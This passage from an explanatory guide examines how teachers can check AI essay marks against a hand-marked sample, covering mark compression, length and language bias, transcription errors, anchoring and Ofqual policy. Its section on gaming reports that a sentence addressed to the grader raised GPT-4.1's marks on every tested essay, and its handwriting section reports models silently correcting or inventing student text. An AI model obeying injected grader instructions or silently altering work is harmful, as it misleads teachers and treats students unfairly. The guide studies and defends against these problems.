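| 30 | 10 | ±0.27 | ±0.21 | 26% | 12 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 17 | ±0.19 | ±0.15 | 8% | 7 | 4 |
| 75 | 25 | ±0.13 | ±0.10 | 1% | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 33 | ±0.09 | ±0.07 | 0.1% | 2 | 8 |

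## Where human and machine marks part

Human and machine marks tend to differ most on the best and weakest essays, on unusually long or polished ones, and on the work of some groups of students. A sample of 30 essays can reveal such a pattern if it affects a large share of the essays and the gaps are large.

### The best and weakest essays

*AI in University Assessment*, a recent study from OpRaise, a project led from the University of Cambridge, covers 761 psychology essays volunteered by 125 students at three UK universities. The students wrote all of them for formal assessments between 2022 and 2025. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the essays out of 100, each using the prompt that had worked best on 153 of them. Corsi and colleagues' comparison of 27 prompts, described earlier, comes from the same project.

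All three models compressed the marks. On average, each gave several marks too few to an essay that examiners had marked 75, and several too many to one marked 50. A first-class mark in the UK starts at 70, so some first-class essays would have fallen below that. The spread of the machine marks ranged from 0.47 times the human spread (Gemini on Cambridge essays) to 0.82 times (Claude on Nottingham essays). Even an excellent predictor of human marks would narrow the spread somewhat, so 0.82 may not be a fault, but 0.47 is much narrower than that would explain.

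Combining the three models did not remove the compression, because their marks agreed with one another far more than with the examiners' marks. QWK was above 0.74 for every pair of models, but only 0.33 to 0.61 between their combined marks and the examiners'. When the models marked 100 of the essays again, they gave identical marks 84% to 99% of the time. So running a model twice, or using a second model, would do little to reveal this problem.

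*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps. The study used 50 first-year bioscience essays of about 1,500 words, chosen from 450 to cover a wide range of marks. One academic had marked each essay on seven criteria. ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant then marked them under four conditions, two of which included examples of human marking.

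According to the study's statistical model, the machine would give about 16 marks more than a human to an essay the human marked at 50, and about 13 fewer to one the human marked at 80. The two essays would get about 66 and 67 from the machine, which would hardly distinguish a weak essay from an outstanding one. The estimate combines the overall marks with those for the seven criteria, where human and machine disagreed more, so it may exaggerate the problem for overall marks.

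Regression to the mean also explains part of the gap, because Kay and colleagues chose the essays by one person's mark and then used that mark as the standard. If a second academic's marks had correlated at 0.75 with the first's, the second academic would have given the two essays about 54 and 76. This would account for roughly 4 marks of the 16-mark gap and 4 of the 13-mark gap.

The marks also depended on how the essays were given to the model. When Kay and colleagues gave ChatGPT-4o only the rubric and an essay, its average mark was about 1 above the human average. When they gave it all 50 essays one after another in a single chat, its average was 7 above. GPT-5.1 went from almost 4 below to 7 above, and both models' marks were least spread out in this condition. The researchers could not explain the effect, but a teacher can avoid it by starting a new chat for each essay.

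Kay and colleagues suggest that rubrics contribute to compression when only words such as "good", "excellent" and "outstanding" separate the top levels. Experienced markers have learned what these words mean in practice, but a model has little information for telling them apart. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Training a model on marked essays may not solve the problem either. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used an open-weight model trained on 480 human-marked essays to mark 12,100 others from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. The test's human markers had placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model placed 42% of the low essays and 27% of the high ones in the medium band.

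A random sample of 30 essays would usually reveal strong compression. For the open-weight models described earlier, the machine's marks typically have 0.62 times the spread of the human marks and a correlation of 0.53 with them. With those figures, the 95% interval for the ratio of the spreads would run from about 0.45 to 0.85. A ratio of 0.82 would be hard to distinguish from no compression.

The sample is much less useful for estimating the size of the errors among the best essays. In the running example, about 11 of the 150 essays deserve a 5 or 6. A sample of 30 would include about two of them on average, and has an 8% chance of including none.

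### Length, polish and undeveloped work

The findings on length seem to conflict. OPRAISE found the models gave higher marks to longer essays, while length had almost no bearing on the examiners' marks. In the American school essays that Rangel and Davalos used, human marks followed length much more closely than machine marks did. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that models were too generous to short, undeveloped essays.

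These results can all be true, because the studies compare the machine with different people marking different work. Suppose a model gives an extra 0.3 of a mark for every 100 words on any assignment. Schoolteachers marking short timed essays give an extra 0.6, because students who write more have usually developed their ideas further. University examiners give nothing extra, because their students had a word limit and most came close to it. The table shows how much the model and each group of markers would add or subtract, compared with an essay of average length.

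| Essay | Schoolteacher | University examiner | Machine | Machine minus teacher | Machine minus examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words shorter | −1.2 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 200 words longer | +1.2 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

The same machine marks short essays more generously than the schoolteacher and more harshly than the examiner. The real studies also used different models and prompts, so this may not be the whole explanation. None of them shows whether people or machines give length the right weight.

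Mathew and colleagues had six GPT and Llama models mark about 3,350 American school essays and 1,917 essays by university students learning English. Human marks rose steeply with length. The researchers then read essays on which the models and human markers disagreed most. Many of the essays the models overrated were readable and on topic but gave little support for their claims. Human markers gave these very low marks, while the models often credited them for answering the question. The newest model in the study was GPT-5 mini, so current models may not make the same mistake.

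The studies largely agree that models give more weight to polished language than people do. Mathew and colleagues found that models often marked down well-developed essays for small errors that human markers overlooked. A grammar checker found at least one error, most often in spelling, in every essay with the top human mark. In OPRAISE's study, the models gave higher marks to essays with a wider vocabulary and more complex sentences, but these features had little relation to the examiners' marks. The strongest of these links, for vocabulary, was only small to medium.

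*Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. The model Qwen gave more weight to grammar, vocabulary and sentence structure, especially in the better essays. Human markers tolerated minor errors and cared more about content and visual presentation. The two sets of overall marks were still highly consistent, so close agreement on marks does not prove that people and machines judge the same qualities.

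A scoring system can be designed to ignore polish. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a system that their company, Acuity Insights, had built to assess skills such as teamwork, not writing. They randomly changed characters in 545 short answers. Scores hardly moved until about 30% of characters had been changed, when the text was barely legible. The answers averaged only 54 words, and the company had an interest in a good result, but the study suggests that sensitivity to spelling depends partly on what a system is built to assess.

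A teacher can look for these patterns by plotting the gap between the two marks (machine minus human) against word count. For the median model in Rangel and Davalos's study, the published figures imply a correlation of about −0.55 between this gap and essay length. With a sample of 30 essays, a teacher would detect a correlation that strong about nine times in ten, but would detect one of 0.2 only about one time in five, so a mild preference for elaborate vocabulary would probably be missed.

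Adding or subtracting the same number of marks on every essay cannot fix either pattern. A formula that includes length can raise agreement with the human marks, but it carries the risks described earlier. Specifying in the rubric how much minor errors should count is safer, provided the teacher tests the revised rubric on other essays.

### Different kinds of writing

Results from one kind of writing may not apply to another. In OPRAISE's study, the models' combined marks were closest to the human marks at Cambridge and furthest from them at Manchester Metropolitan.

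| University | Essays | Written as | Same degree class | Average gap, out of 100 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 133 | Supervised exams | 63% | 5.2 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 172 | Exams and coursework | 53% | 5.2 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 456 | Coursework | 35% | 8.3 | 0.36 |

In the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the researchers suggest that the difference comes from the range of grades, which was narrowest at Cambridge and widest at Manchester Metropolitan. This makes sense for the first measure, because when most essays fall in one or two classes, a machine that gives middling marks will often pick the right class.

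The range of grades cannot easily explain the rank correlations. Essays of similar quality are harder to put in order, so the narrow range at Cambridge should have lowered its correlation, yet that correlation was the highest of the three. The models may be better at ordering exam essays than coursework. Students have time to edit coursework and get help with the language, which could leave fewer visible differences between strong and weak work. But the universities also differed in their students, assignments and examiners, so the study does not isolate the effect of coursework. A fair test would compare exam essays and coursework by the same students on the same course.

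A change of topic seems to matter less than a change of task. Gayed's model was trained on essays on two topics and then marked essays on eight others from the same test. QWK was similar for all eight, from 0.68 to 0.73.

Mathew and colleagues' results show that a model's agreement with human marks can change with the task. On one set of American school essays, Llama 2 had the second-highest QWK of the six models (0.28), but on the essays by university students learning English, it had the lowest (0.12). Its ordinary correlation with the human marks on the university students' essays was still 0.45, almost the best of the six. It ordered those essays about as well as any other model but marked most of them too high, and a correction worked out on the school essays would not have fixed this.

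Machine marks may also be less reliable for individual criteria than for a whole essay. In Kay and colleagues' study, overall marks for single essays ranged from 24 below the human mark to 21 above it. For organisation, the range was 37 below to 40 above. Average marks were up to 16 too high for content and up to 8 too low for presentation, and these errors partly cancel in the total. A teacher who returns marks for each criterion should check each set of marks against the sample.

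A sample of 30 essays from the assignment tests the machine on the kind of writing it has to mark, which no published study can do. The sample is less informative if the 150 essays answer several questions. If there are three questions with 50 essays each, and the sample includes ten essays on each question, the 95% interval for the average gap between human and machine marks on one question is about ±0.5 of a mark.

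### Groups of students

If machines are stricter than people about minor language errors, students writing in a second language are likely to lose the most marks. Gayed's study tests the related question of whether essays that human markers rated similarly get different machine marks depending on the writer's first language. The essay collection it uses contains 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 languages.

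In every band, the model gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average difference was 0.21 among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. The model moved 51% of the European group's low essays up to medium, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. In the high band, it agreed with the human markers on 86% of essays by German speakers and 52% of those by Japanese speakers.

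The mix of languages in the training essays does not explain this. Korean speakers wrote 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers wrote 52, but the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed also describes an earlier study by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), in which a version of GPT-3.5 trained on marked essays gave higher marks than people did to all four groups tested, with the largest gap for German speakers.

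Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be responding to features of writing that vary with first language but should not affect the mark. Or the European group's essays may be better than the East Asian group's within the same band, because each band covers a wide range of quality.

The second explanation could account for much of the difference. The high band held 43% of the European group's essays and 22% of the East Asian group's, so the European essays in any band were probably nearer its top. Human error adds to this, because a stronger group has more essays that markers placed in too low a band. If scores in each group follow a bell curve and the human scores have a reliability of 0.8, these two effects together would produce about half of the difference in the low and medium bands and most of it in the high band. The rest could be bias, but confirming that would require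 the original human marks, which the collection does not include.

Removing names from essays may not prevent bias. *Does the Prompt-Based Large Language Model Recognize Students’ Demographics and Introduce Bias* used more than 25,000 student essays to test whether GPT-4o could infer a writer's gender or first-language background from the text, and found that it could to some extent. A model could also treat groups differently without identifying them, by marking down errors that one group makes more often.

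A sample of 30 is far too small to detect a difference of 0.3 of a mark between two groups. If the gaps between human and machine marks have a standard deviation of 0.8, you would need about 110 essays from each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. A single class cannot provide that many, so the evidence has to come from a school or exam board that collects results over several years. The teacher can mark every essay from a small group in the class, as described earlier.

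### Handwritten work

Before a model marks a handwritten essay, software usually has to turn it into typed text. This stops neat or messy handwriting from influencing the judge. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* illustrates this human bias with comments from experienced examiners. But the software can change what the student wrote, and the model then marks the altered version.

Transcription software can make a student's work look better than it is, because it predicts likely words and so can turn a misspelling into the correct word or a muddled phrase into a sensible one. *Recognizing Learner Handwriting Retaining Orthographic Errors for Enabling Fine-Grained Error Feedback* (2023) found that handwriting recognition removed the spelling errors that teachers wanted to give feedback on. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) gives the example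 of a student who wrote 3 + 2 = 6. GPT-4.1-mini transcribed the work three times and silently corrected the mistake on the third. Telling the model not to correct errors prevented this in the example but did not eliminate such corrections elsewhere.

The worst cases involve very young children. No More Marking's *AI handwriting transcriptions* explains that software can turn loops, dots and stray marks into complex sentences. A script that no teacher could read may then win its comparisons with other children's work. The company says it has a system to catch and correct such errors, but it also recommends looking through the original scripts for unreadable ones and checking the transcriptions, especially when a result looks odd. In a comment on the company's *Solving marking at scale!*, a reader from a school that uses the service said the school was considering limiting AI to half of the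 judgements for young writers, partly because of this problem.

Transcription can also make an essay look worse than it is. In *Automatic Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation in Basque Language Learning* (2025), the transcription software misread about 3% of characters, and models sometimes treated these errors as the learner's own. At that rate, a 300-word essay would contain around 50 wrong characters. Walsh and Ivan's results suggest that such errors matter little when the rubric covers only ideas, but they matter much more when it rewards accurate spelling.

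Transcription can cause more errors than marking does. *Automated Grading of Handwritten Mathematics Using Vision-Capable LLMs* (2026) reports that transcription errors caused most of the disagreements between machine and human marks on university maths questions. On one question, they accounted for 92% of the errors by Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model tested. GPT-5.1 misapplied the rubric on that question more often than it made transcription errors.

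The teacher's sample can reveal these errors only if the teacher marks the original handwriting. A teacher who marks the typed version sees the same altered text as the machine, so their marks may agree perfectly. If the software regularly corrects spelling, a sample of 30 should show it, because the machine's spelling marks will be too high. If the software invents only one or two essays in a set of 150, the sample will probably not include them. Glancing at every script beside its transcription would catch most invented essays and takes much less time than marking.

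### Essays written to please the machine

Students who know that a machine will mark their work may write for it by adding padding or impressive vocabulary, and a few may include text meant to influence the machine directly. *The ethics of deploying Large Language Models in high-stakes automarking* (Morley and Walland, 2025) notes that research on marking with language models has focused more on accuracy than on deliberate manipulation.

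Christodoulou has tried to think of ways a student could get an undeserved top mark from No More Marking's AI judges and has found none that she thinks would work. After each assessment, she reads the best and weakest essays and those on which the AI and teachers disagreed most. In her experience, the large disagreements mostly come from teachers pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. Teachers also see every piece of writing twice, which she expects would alert the company to a problem.

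Walsh and Ivan's tests offer some support, though they used a different system and much shorter answers. Repeating the whole answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 on a scale from 1 to 5. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer without changing the average. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful, which a student could memorise, raised the average slightly, to 3.28.

There are also good reasons to doubt that AI judging resists gaming. Most published results come from essays whose writers had little reason to try to influence a machine, so they cannot show what will happen once students have one. Failing to think of a way to game the AI is also weaker evidence than a systematic search that finds none. Christodoulou herself lists resistance to gaming as unfinished work, along with whether teaching will change once teachers know that AI is judging the writing.

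*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* reports a small experiment in which adding a sentence addressed to the grader raised GPT-4.1's marks on all 100 essays tested, by an average of 6.4 points out of 27. The experiment used one older model that gave marks directly, so it does not show how well newer models or comparative judgement would resist this manipulation. A human reader would notice such a sentence at once, but humans read only a sample of the essays.

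Two human comparisons per essay give limited protection against manipulated essays. If a teacher prefers another essay to a manipulated one, the teacher disagrees with the AI, but teachers and AI disagree on about 17% of pairs anyway. The disagreement would stand out only if the manipulated essay had a much higher score than the one the teacher preferred.

If three of the 150 students used such a trick, a random sample of 30 would miss all three about half the time. Searching every essay for remarks addressed to the marker is quick and doesn't depend on the sample. Gradual changes in style are harder to search for. If most of the class started using elaborate vocabulary because it earns marks, the average gap between the machine's marks and the teacher's would shift. A new sample could show the shift, but an adjustment worked out earlier would no longer be right.

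### What a sample of 30 can reveal and repair

The table groups these disagreements by whether and how a random sample of 30 of the 150 essays can help address them. An overall adjustment is a single rule the teacher uses to change the marks of every essay.

| Disagreement | What the sample shows | What the teacher can do |
|---|---|---|
| **An overall adjustment repairs it** | | |
| All marks too high or too low | The average gap, to within about ±0.3 of a mark | Add or subtract the gap |
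| One criterion marked too harshly throughout | The average gap for that criterion | Correct that criterion separately |
| Marks too close together, but in nearly the right order | A narrower spread than the teacher's | Stretch the marks |
| **The sample can reveal it, but an overall adjustment cannot repair it** | | |
| Marks bunched and in a poor order | A narrow spread and a low correlation | Improve the prompt, change the model or mark by hand |
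| Gaps that depend strongly on length | A clear slope when plotted against word count | Revise the rubric and test it again |
| Transcription that regularly corrects spelling | Spelling marks too high, if the teacher reads the originals | Change the transcription instructions or mark spelling by hand |
| **A small sample will usually miss it or measure it poorly** | | |
| Size of the errors on the very best essays | About two such essays | Read more essays from the top of the order |
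| A mild preference for elaborate language | Usually no clear pattern | Look for evidence from larger studies |
| A gap of a few tenths of a mark between groups | Too few essays from each group | Combine results across classes and years |
| A few invented or badly garbled transcriptions | Often none | Compare every script with its transcription |
| A few essays containing text aimed at the machine | Often none | Search every essay |

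## What the human check can get wrong

The comparisons so far use the teacher's marks as the standard, allowing for some error. But those 30 marks may be too harsh, swayed by handwriting or influenced by the machine's marks. They may also have the same faults as the machine's marks, in which case close agreement hides those faults.

A common argument for AI marking has three steps:

1. Two people who judge the same essays agree to a certain degree.
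2. The machine agrees with people about as often.
3. Therefore the machine marks as well as a person.

Christodoulou makes a similar argument about No More Marking's AI judges. They agree with people almost as often as people agree with each other, so she concludes that the AI judges and people broadly value the same things in children's writing. Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, which can be compared only if both come from similar essays. Step 3 can be wrong even when both measurements are right.

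### A machine that only counts words

Suppose a machine gives higher marks to longer essays and ignores everything else. Two teachers mark the same 150 essays, and they too reward length. In this class, length is unrelated to the quality of the argument. The table shows two versions. In the first, length explains 75% of the variation in each teacher's marks and the rest is random error. In the second, length explains 64%, the quality of the argument explains 11%, and the remaining 25% is random error.

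| Correlation | Teachers reward only length | Teachers also reward argument a little |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher with teacher | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Machine with teacher | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Teacher with quality of argument | 0 | 0.33 |
| Machine with quality of argument | 0 | 0 |

The machine agrees with each teacher better than the teachers agree with each other, but its marks contain no information about the argument. If the teachers reward only length, a sample of their marks can't reveal this fault, and marking all 150 essays would only measure the agreement more precisely.

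If the teachers also reward argument a little, double marking gives some evidence that the machine does not. Among essays of the same length, two teachers' marks would still correlate at about 0.31, while the machine would give all those essays the same mark. But with 30 double-marked essays, a correlation that small would be detected only slightly more than a third of the time.

Real marks can come close to this. Human marks correlated strongly with length in the essays that Rangel and Davalos used, though the longer essays may well have been better. No More Marking quotes an examiner from a 2018 Ofqual study of GCSE English marking, who said that a candidate who writes two and a half sides of readable paragraphs often gets 5 out of 8, even "if you read none of these words".

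Christodoulou also offers evidence that doesn't rely on agreement. The AI's scores rise as children get older, quickly at first and then more slowly, which fits earlier research on writing. Children's scores in one session also correlate strongly with their scores in the next, and the correlation is about the same in schools judged by AI as in schools judged by people. These results rule out random marking, but scoring essays by word count might well produce both patterns, because older children write more and a child who writes a lot in one session probably does so in the next.

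Better tests separate length from quality. A teacher can give the machine a few edited copies of essays, with a paragraph repeated, the supporting evidence removed or the second half cut off, and see whether the marks change as they should. In *Principles of AI use in marking* (2026), a working paper for Ofqual, Joanna Williamson points out that without such test evidence nobody can tell whether a model based its mark on only the first half of an answer. Asking the model for its reasons isn't enough to find out, because research she cites found that a model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached the mark.

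### The ceiling on agreement

The 0.87 in the table is also the ceiling mentioned earlier for a perfect machine, one that gives each essay the average mark of a large panel of similar teachers. If each teacher's mark is that average plus an independent error, two teachers have only the panel average in common:

$$r_{\text{two teachers}} = \frac{s_p^2}{s_p^2+s_e^2} \qquad r_{\text{perfect machine, teacher}} = \frac{s_p}{\sqrt{s_p^2+s_e^2}} = \sqrt{r_{\text{two teachers}}}$$

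Here s<sub>p</sub> is the standard deviation of the panel averages, and s<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of one teacher's errors. If two teachers correlate at 0.75, the perfect machine correlates with either teacher at √0.75, or 0.87.

Dividing a machine's correlation with one teacher by 0.87 estimates its correlation with the panel. A machine that correlates with one teacher at 0.75 would correlate with the panel at 0.87, the same as a single teacher. So the three-step argument supports the narrower conclusion that the machine predicts the panel's marks about as well as one teacher would. It doesn't show whether the panel rewards the right things.

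The less reliable the human marks are, the lower the highest correlation a machine can reach with them. If two markers correlate at only 0.2, even a perfect machine would correlate at just 0.45 with either of them. Human markers also agreed weakly on the physics essays in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, so the models' low correlation with the human marks does not prove that the models ordered the essays badly.

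A machine's marks can also correlate with a teacher's as well as another teacher's do, yet contain a different kind of error. According to guidelines from the testing organisation ETS, cited by Williamson, differences between two people's marks reflect their individual quirks, while differences between a machine's marks and a person's may also include a systematic difference. Suppose six teachers each mark one of a student's assignments, with independent errors of typically half a mark. Those errors partly cancel, so the student's average is typically off by about 0.2 marks. If one machine marks all six and takes off half a mark each time for second-language phrasing, the average is half a mark too low.

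### How one teacher's severity spreads

Suppose the teacher marks half a mark lower than most colleagues would, and the machine's marks match the colleagues'. In the sample, the machine's marks look half a mark too high. The teacher subtracts 0.5 from them, and all 150 students now get half a mark less than most colleagues would give, including the 120 whose essays the teacher never read. The measured bias falls to zero, so the statistics look better.

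The same teacher would have been just as severe marking all 150 essays by hand. But if five teachers had marked 30 essays each, one severe marker would have affected 30 students instead of 150. Calibrating to one teacher treats everyone alike, which is fair within the set but unfair if the marks are compared with those of other classes.

A teacher can also become harsher or more lenient over ten hours of marking. If they mark the sample from weakest to strongest and get harsher along the way, they will seem to disagree with the machine about the best essays. Shuffling the 30 essays prevents this and hides where the machine ranked each one.

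Only a comparison with another marker can show how severely the teacher marks. The next table shows what a colleague adds by marking some of the 30 essays again without seeing the teacher's marks. It assumes marks with a standard deviation of 1.0, a correlation of 0.75 between the two markers and 20 minutes per essay.

| Essays marked twice | Extra hours | Precision of the difference in severity | 95% interval for the correlation |
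|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | ±0.5 | 0.23 to 0.94 |
| 15 | 5 | ±0.4 | 0.39 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 10 | ±0.2 | 0.53 to 0.87 |

If two people both marked only ten of the essays, the results would reveal only a large difference in how harshly they mark, and would show little about how well they agree on the order. Marking all 30 twice gives a useful estimate of both. Averaging the two marks also makes a better standard, and raises the highest correlation a perfect machine could reach from 0.87 to 0.93.

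The first teacher could instead spend those ten hours marking 30 new essays. That would narrow the interval for the average gap between human and machine marks from ±0.27 to ±0.16, but it wouldn't show how severely the teacher marks. If students will compare marks across classes, having the colleague mark is the better use of the time. But two teachers from the same department may share a bias, such as a liking for long essays.

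### Human errors that the machine exposes

A machine's marks can also reveal mistakes in the human ones. After four large assessments of pupils in Years 4 to 9 (aged about 8 to 14), No More Marking reviewed the widest disagreements between teachers and AI, and asked schools to do the same. It concluded that "all the big disagreements are human howlers". These disagreements made up about one judgement in a thousand. On its help pages, the company now gives the figure as 0.2% to 0.3%, and attributes most of these disagreements to slips such as clicking the wrong button. According to Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, Christodoulou has since said the same of the big disagreements across 400,000 pieces of writing.

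Messy handwriting caused many of these errors. In one case, a teacher looked again at a pair of scripts and accepted that poor handwriting had influenced the decision too much. The examiners in the 2018 study also made guesses about the writer from the page, and one said of a scruffy script, "this is definitely a boy".

The company's review is good evidence that teachers make such mistakes, but weaker evidence that its AI does not. The company does not report whether the reviewers knew which choice was the AI's. The comparison is also uneven because it sets one click by a teacher against a score that combines many AI decisions, which would mostly hide a single absurd decision by the AI.

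In the company's early trials, the AI made the baffling errors, but those trials compared a single AI mark with the average mark of a large group of teachers. In both cases, the side that made a single judgement appeared to make the glaring errors. A fairer test would compare single AI decisions with single human ones, using a large panel's average as the standard. The company also reports a few smaller disagreements in which it thinks the AI was wrong.

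Teachers probably make more slips than the widest disagreements suggest. In the company's largest test, teachers contradicted the AI on an estimated 1.5% of the pairs with the widest gaps. If those were all slips, and slips were equally likely on every pair, teachers made about 2,000 slips in their 133,983 decisions. Most would go unnoticed, because a wrong click on two similar essays looks like a difference of opinion.

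Averaging many judges' decisions removes slips but not a prejudice that most of the judges share. If nearly every judge marks down untidy work, 20 judgements will measure the penalty more precisely without reducing it. No More Marking now lets teachers switch between the handwriting and a typed transcription, so they can check the transcription for errors and then mark the typed text.

Teachers' knowledge of their students can distort marks too. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites evidence of racial and gender bias in teachers' marks, and of a halo effect, in which earlier experience of a student affects later marks. It proposes using AI to flag inconsistent human marks for review. Removing names before marking reduces both problems, at least when the teacher doesn't recognise the handwriting.

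Rereading only the essays where the two marks differ would make the machine look better than it is, because the teacher would correct mistakes that lowered agreement and leave those that raised it. If the machine matched 12 of the 30 marks and the teacher then changed three others to the machine's mark, exact agreement would rise from 40% to 50%, even if three of the 12 matching marks were also mistakes. It would be fairer to reread some of the matching essays too, in random order and with both marks hidden.

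### RM Compare's objection

RM Compare, a competitor of No More Marking, sells software for comparative judgement by people. RM Compare's *The Human Skill That Still Eludes AI* argues that when teachers make only a small share of the decisions, their judgements are used to calibrate the AI and are no longer the standard. It also warns of construct drift, in which "good writing" gradually comes to mean whatever a model can recognise. In its preferred design, people build a scale from their own comparisons. Developers then train a model to match that scale and keep checking it against new human judgements. People still decide high-stakes results.

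The objection is strong when human and AI decisions go into one scale, because the AI's decisions can almost erase the teachers' preferences. Suppose teachers prefer an original essay to an otherwise equal one 80% of the time, while the AI chooses it 50% of the time. If the AI makes 90% of the decisions, the essay wins 53% of its comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the essay would be 1.39 above its rival on a scale built from the teachers' decisions alone, but it is only 0.12 above on the combined scale.

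It is much weaker when the human marks serve as a separate test. If people mark thirty randomly chosen essays without seeing the machine's marks, their marks are an independent standard, even though they cover only a fifth of the set. No More Marking ran this kind of test when it compared human decisions with a scale built by AI.

RM Compare's own design is also open to the word-counting problem. If its judges favour longer essays, those essays will score higher on its scale, however many comparisons the judges make. The firm has a commercial interest in human judging, though RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* says the wider company is adding AI marking to its assessment platform, alongside human involvement.

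### Seeing the machine's mark first

A teacher who sees the machine's mark before deciding may shift their own mark towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The best direct evidence comes from *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), which reports a randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half were told that the suggestion came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI. A checklist stated which of five answers were right, so the correct mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others.

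| Suggested mark | Correct mark | Average distance from the correct mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was 0.20, or 14%. After adjusting for teachers' characteristics and region, it was 0.30, or 22%, with a 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.50. The AI label made no clear difference to how teachers corrected the lenient mark. The label's effect on the harsh mark was clearest among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

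The size of the errors under both labels is more striking than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the harsh suggestion of 5 unchanged would have been 3 marks out, and on average teachers corrected only about half of that error, even with the answers in front of them. Anchoring probably explains some of this, but every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how far out they would have been without one. It also used short answers with a checklist, and essays leave more room for doubt.

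*Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) tested a different sequence. Ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones first marked 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. They then saw the machine's marks, confidence and explanations, and could revise their own marks. The trainees' average agreement with the official marks, measured by QWK, rose from 0.53 to 0.66. The experienced teachers' average rose from 0.71 to 0.77, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

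The machine alone scored 0.73 on these essays, so the trainees would have done better by copying its marks. The experienced teachers ended slightly above it, which suggests they used its marks selectively. Their marks also moved closer to one another, but this is weak evidence of greater accuracy, since they had all seen the same machine marks. No group reread the essays without help, so some of the gain may come from rereading. The researchers did not test what happens when the machine's marks are misleading.

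Good evidence on how far a suggested mark shifts experienced teachers' essay marks is still lacking, but two registered studies may help. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Tajali (2026), in *Teacher Biases and AI*, registered a trial comparing teachers who mark with no AI, with an untrained AI and with a trained one. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* describes a planned experiment with about 1,500 teachers, including a group that sees no suggested mark. Neither registration reports results.

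Even moderate anchoring would make the machine look more accurate than it is. Suppose a machine's marks have a correlation of 0.53 with the teacher's and 0.62 times their spread, as was typical of the open-weight models described earlier. If the teacher moved each mark a quarter of the way towards the machine's, the correlation would rise to 0.66, and moving each mark halfway would raise it to 0.80. The teacher should therefore record all 30 marks before seeing the machine's, much as Texas hides its engine's scores from human scorers.

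### Ofqual's position

Joanna Williamson (not the Williamson behind the 0.70 threshold) distinguishes four claims about machine marks in a working paper that Ofqual published in January 2026. The machine may predict the marks people would give, complement human judgement by measuring some things better and others worse, replicate human marking with all its flaws, or improve on human marking. Agreement with people, on its own, supports only the claim of prediction. For example, the word counter predicts teachers' marks very well, even though counting words is not a defensible way to mark essays.

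Williamson concludes that agreement with human marks does not by itself show that AI marks are valid, meaning that they reflect what the assessment is supposed to measure. The quality of the human marks often limits how strong the case for AI marking can be. Even close agreement with valid human marks is not enough to show that the AI's marks are valid, because people and machines can reach similar marks by attending to different things. Williamson finds no general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications and calls for evidence from each qualification, with its own students and types of question.

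Some philosophers object that this holds machines to a double standard, since nobody can directly observe how an examiner reaches a judgement either. Williamson describes the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure's reply that institutions make up for the limits of individual judgement. For examiners, they do this through training, monitoring and appeals. The reply is a good defence of exam boards, but it gives less support to one teacher marking 30 essays alone, with no training on the task and no second marker.

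Ofqual's rules require more than evidence. In September 2023 it wrote to exam boards and other awarding organisations to say that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its regulations, which require a human judgement (Ofqual, 2024). It was also concerned about bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* notes that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person", and that the rule also covers assessments marked by schools and colleges.

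Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for checking human marking and training new markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026, but its announcement says the regulatory approach "remains the same" (reproduced in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

Checking a sample would not seem to satisfy Ofqual's rule or JCQ's coursework rule, because the machine is still the only marker of the unread essays. Reading every essay would satisfy Ofqual's rule, but would use up most of the time saved. Times Higher Education's *Retaining human oversight of AI marking ‘complex’, trial finds* (2026) reports the first findings of a trial in UK universities and colleges, where keeping academics in charge of AI marking proved harder than expected and may save no time in the long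 run.

### Why a check expires

The result of a check applies only to the model, instructions, group of students and task that were tested. Companies can update a model without telling users, and new instructions or a new task can also change the marks. Research on short answers that Williamson cites therefore recommends checking the machine on every new exam, even though the checking uses up much of the time that machine marking saves.

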